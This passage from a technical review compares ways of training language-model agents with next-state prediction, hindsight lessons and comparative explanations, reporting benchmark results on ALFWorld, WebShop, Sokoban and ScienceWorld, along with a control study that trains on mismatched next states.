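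Zhang and colleagues tried two uses for these records. In one, the model learns to predict the state that follows each action and then trains on the expert's actions. In the other, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of its own and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the current state alone. In a shopping task with a $20 budget, for example, the model might write that the red shirt costs $30 while the expert's blue shirt costs $15.

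Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with each of three models from 2024. On ALFWorld, the gains ranged from 3.9 to 7.8 points. Explanations helped most on a travel-planning benchmark with many constraints, where they added 12.8 to 15.0 points.

The most informative comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, with different ways of adding to the expert's demonstrations:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
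|---|---|---|
| Expert's actions only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| With explanations written without seeing any results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| With the model's own actions marked as worse | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| With practice at predicting results | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| With explanations that compare results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

When the model wrote explanations without seeing any results, training on them hurt performance, probably because it invented reasons. These explanations also didn't mention the alternative actions, so the comparison changes two things at once. Marking the same alternatives as worse, without showing their results, helped less than either method that used the results, but this training was unstable and its scores come from just before it collapsed. Together, the comparisons suggest that the observed states helped. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 games, in which the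 4.7-point gain from explanations would be six games.

The explanations are biased because the prompt always treats the expert's action as better. Even if an alternative would have worked just as well, the model has to find fault with it. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing many alternatives could make the explanations less useful for this reason, and that two to four worked best.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with the agent's own hindsight. After a failure, or at regular intervals, the agent names an earlier step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The harness resets the environment and replays the actions up to that step, and the agent chooses again with the lesson in its prompt. In training, the model learns to produce the new action from the original history, without the lesson.

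The lesson can draw on everything that happened after the mistake, whereas SimRollout shows only the results of a short plan. But the new action isn't guaranteed to be better. In the published pseudocode, the harness keeps every revised action, even if the new attempt fails. The model also trains on successful runs to protect its existing skills.

Ge and colleagues started from models already trained with GRPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where the last two columns give the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts:

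| Task | GRPO, one attempt | With revised actions, one attempt | GRPO, 128 attempts | With revised actions, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 58.2% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 78.4% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 67.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| WebShop | 67.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 27.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

The method mainly widened the range of tasks the model could sometimes solve. That helps an agent that can retry with a reliable checker, but not one that gets a single attempt. Continuing GRPO instead gave better single-attempt scores, 70.7% on Sokoban and 71.2% on WebShop. Alternating the two methods raised these to 78.7% and 74.3%, though with extra training cycles. The wider range seems to give GRPO more successes to learn from.

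When Ge and colleagues removed the lesson from the training prompt, the model scored 65.3% on Sokoban, compared with 60.2% when they left it in. This fits Dyna-GRPO's design, which removes the future states when training the model to improve its first draft and keeps them only when training it to revise.

These methods rely on resetting or restoring the environment to collect their data. PIVOT, the training method that Zhou and colleagues built on their rollback experiment, avoids this during reinforcement learning. The model reviews a failed run and identifies the step after which success was no longer possible. It then reassesses the probabilities of its original actions, using a prompt that includes a diagnosis and pictures from around that step, one of them taken just after the action that ruled out success. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards the reassessed ones,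 giving most weight to actions that look better in hindsight.

PIVOT averaged 0.90 over five tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against 0.83 for GRPO from the same starting point. With Qwen3-VL-2B, the averages were 0.92 and 0.82. When Zhou and colleagues used a random step for hindsight instead of the one the model had picked, the 3B model's Sokoban score fell from 0.95 to 0.75, slightly below the 0.78 for plain GRPO, which gives no hindsight.

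### Training on mismatched next states

If predicting next states improves an agent by teaching it how the environment works, training it on wrong next states should remove the benefit. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to predict the observation that follows an action, without training it to complete the tasks, then measured how well it acted.

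In one version, a prediction earned a reward if it was close enough to the true next observation. In a second, mismatched version, the target was a real observation from a different point in the training data. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward. The table shows the results on ALFWorld when the prompt listed the available actions.

| | No training | True next states | Mismatched next states | Random reward |
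|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Correct predictions | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| Steps with no executed action | 63.3% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| Steps spent in loops | 24.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

Training on mismatched states made the model much worse at prediction but produced 89% of the single-attempt gain from training on true states. Even random rewards produced 73% of that gain. The 2.8-point advantage of true states over mismatched ones could be due to chance, because Che and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once.

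Most of the gain more likely came from the drop in failed commands and loops. Nearly two-thirds of the untrained model's steps were commands that didn't run. All three kinds of training fixed much of this, although none rewarded valid commands. They may have strengthened habits the model already had, such as following the required format. The trained models also weighed alternatives and revised their decisions more often while reasoning.

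When the prompt did not list the available actions, the model trained on true next states succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the control with mismatched training and 14.3% for the control with random rewards. On ScienceWorld, no version succeeded in more than 1.7% of attempts, so we can learn little about single-attempt performance from those results.

Che and colleagues also tested the kind of self-distillation COMAP uses for its world model, in which a copy of the model that sees the next observation guides one that doesn't. On ALFWorld, with the actions listed, the success rate was 29.3% when the copy saw true observations and 26.7% when it saw mismatched ones.

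These results seriously weaken the argument that this training improves an agent's actions by improving its predictions. They also cast doubt on the first use of the records in Early Experience, where the model practised predicting results before learning the expert's actions. But Zhang and colleagues compared that model with one that had already learned from demonstrations and solved about 80% of ALFWorld games. Such a model presumably writes few invalid commands, so fixing them could explain less of the gain. Training a version on mismatched results would show how much of the gain depended on the true ones.

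The audit provides less evidence about the methods that train revisions. In Dyna-GRPO, true next states help choose the actions that the model later learns from, so wrong states could lead it to learn worse actions. The explanations in Early Experience would also give false reasons if the results were wrong. In COMAP, the agent still reads a predicted state before each action, and Che and colleagues did not test revision after seeing a predicted state. In PIVOT's random-step test, misplaced hindsight removed the whole gain, which points in the opposite direction from the audit's findings.

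The corresponding control for Dyna-GRPO would show the model mismatched states during SimRollout and leave the rest of the training unchanged. One could credit the whole gain to the true states only if the control's success rate fell to that of ordinary GRPO.
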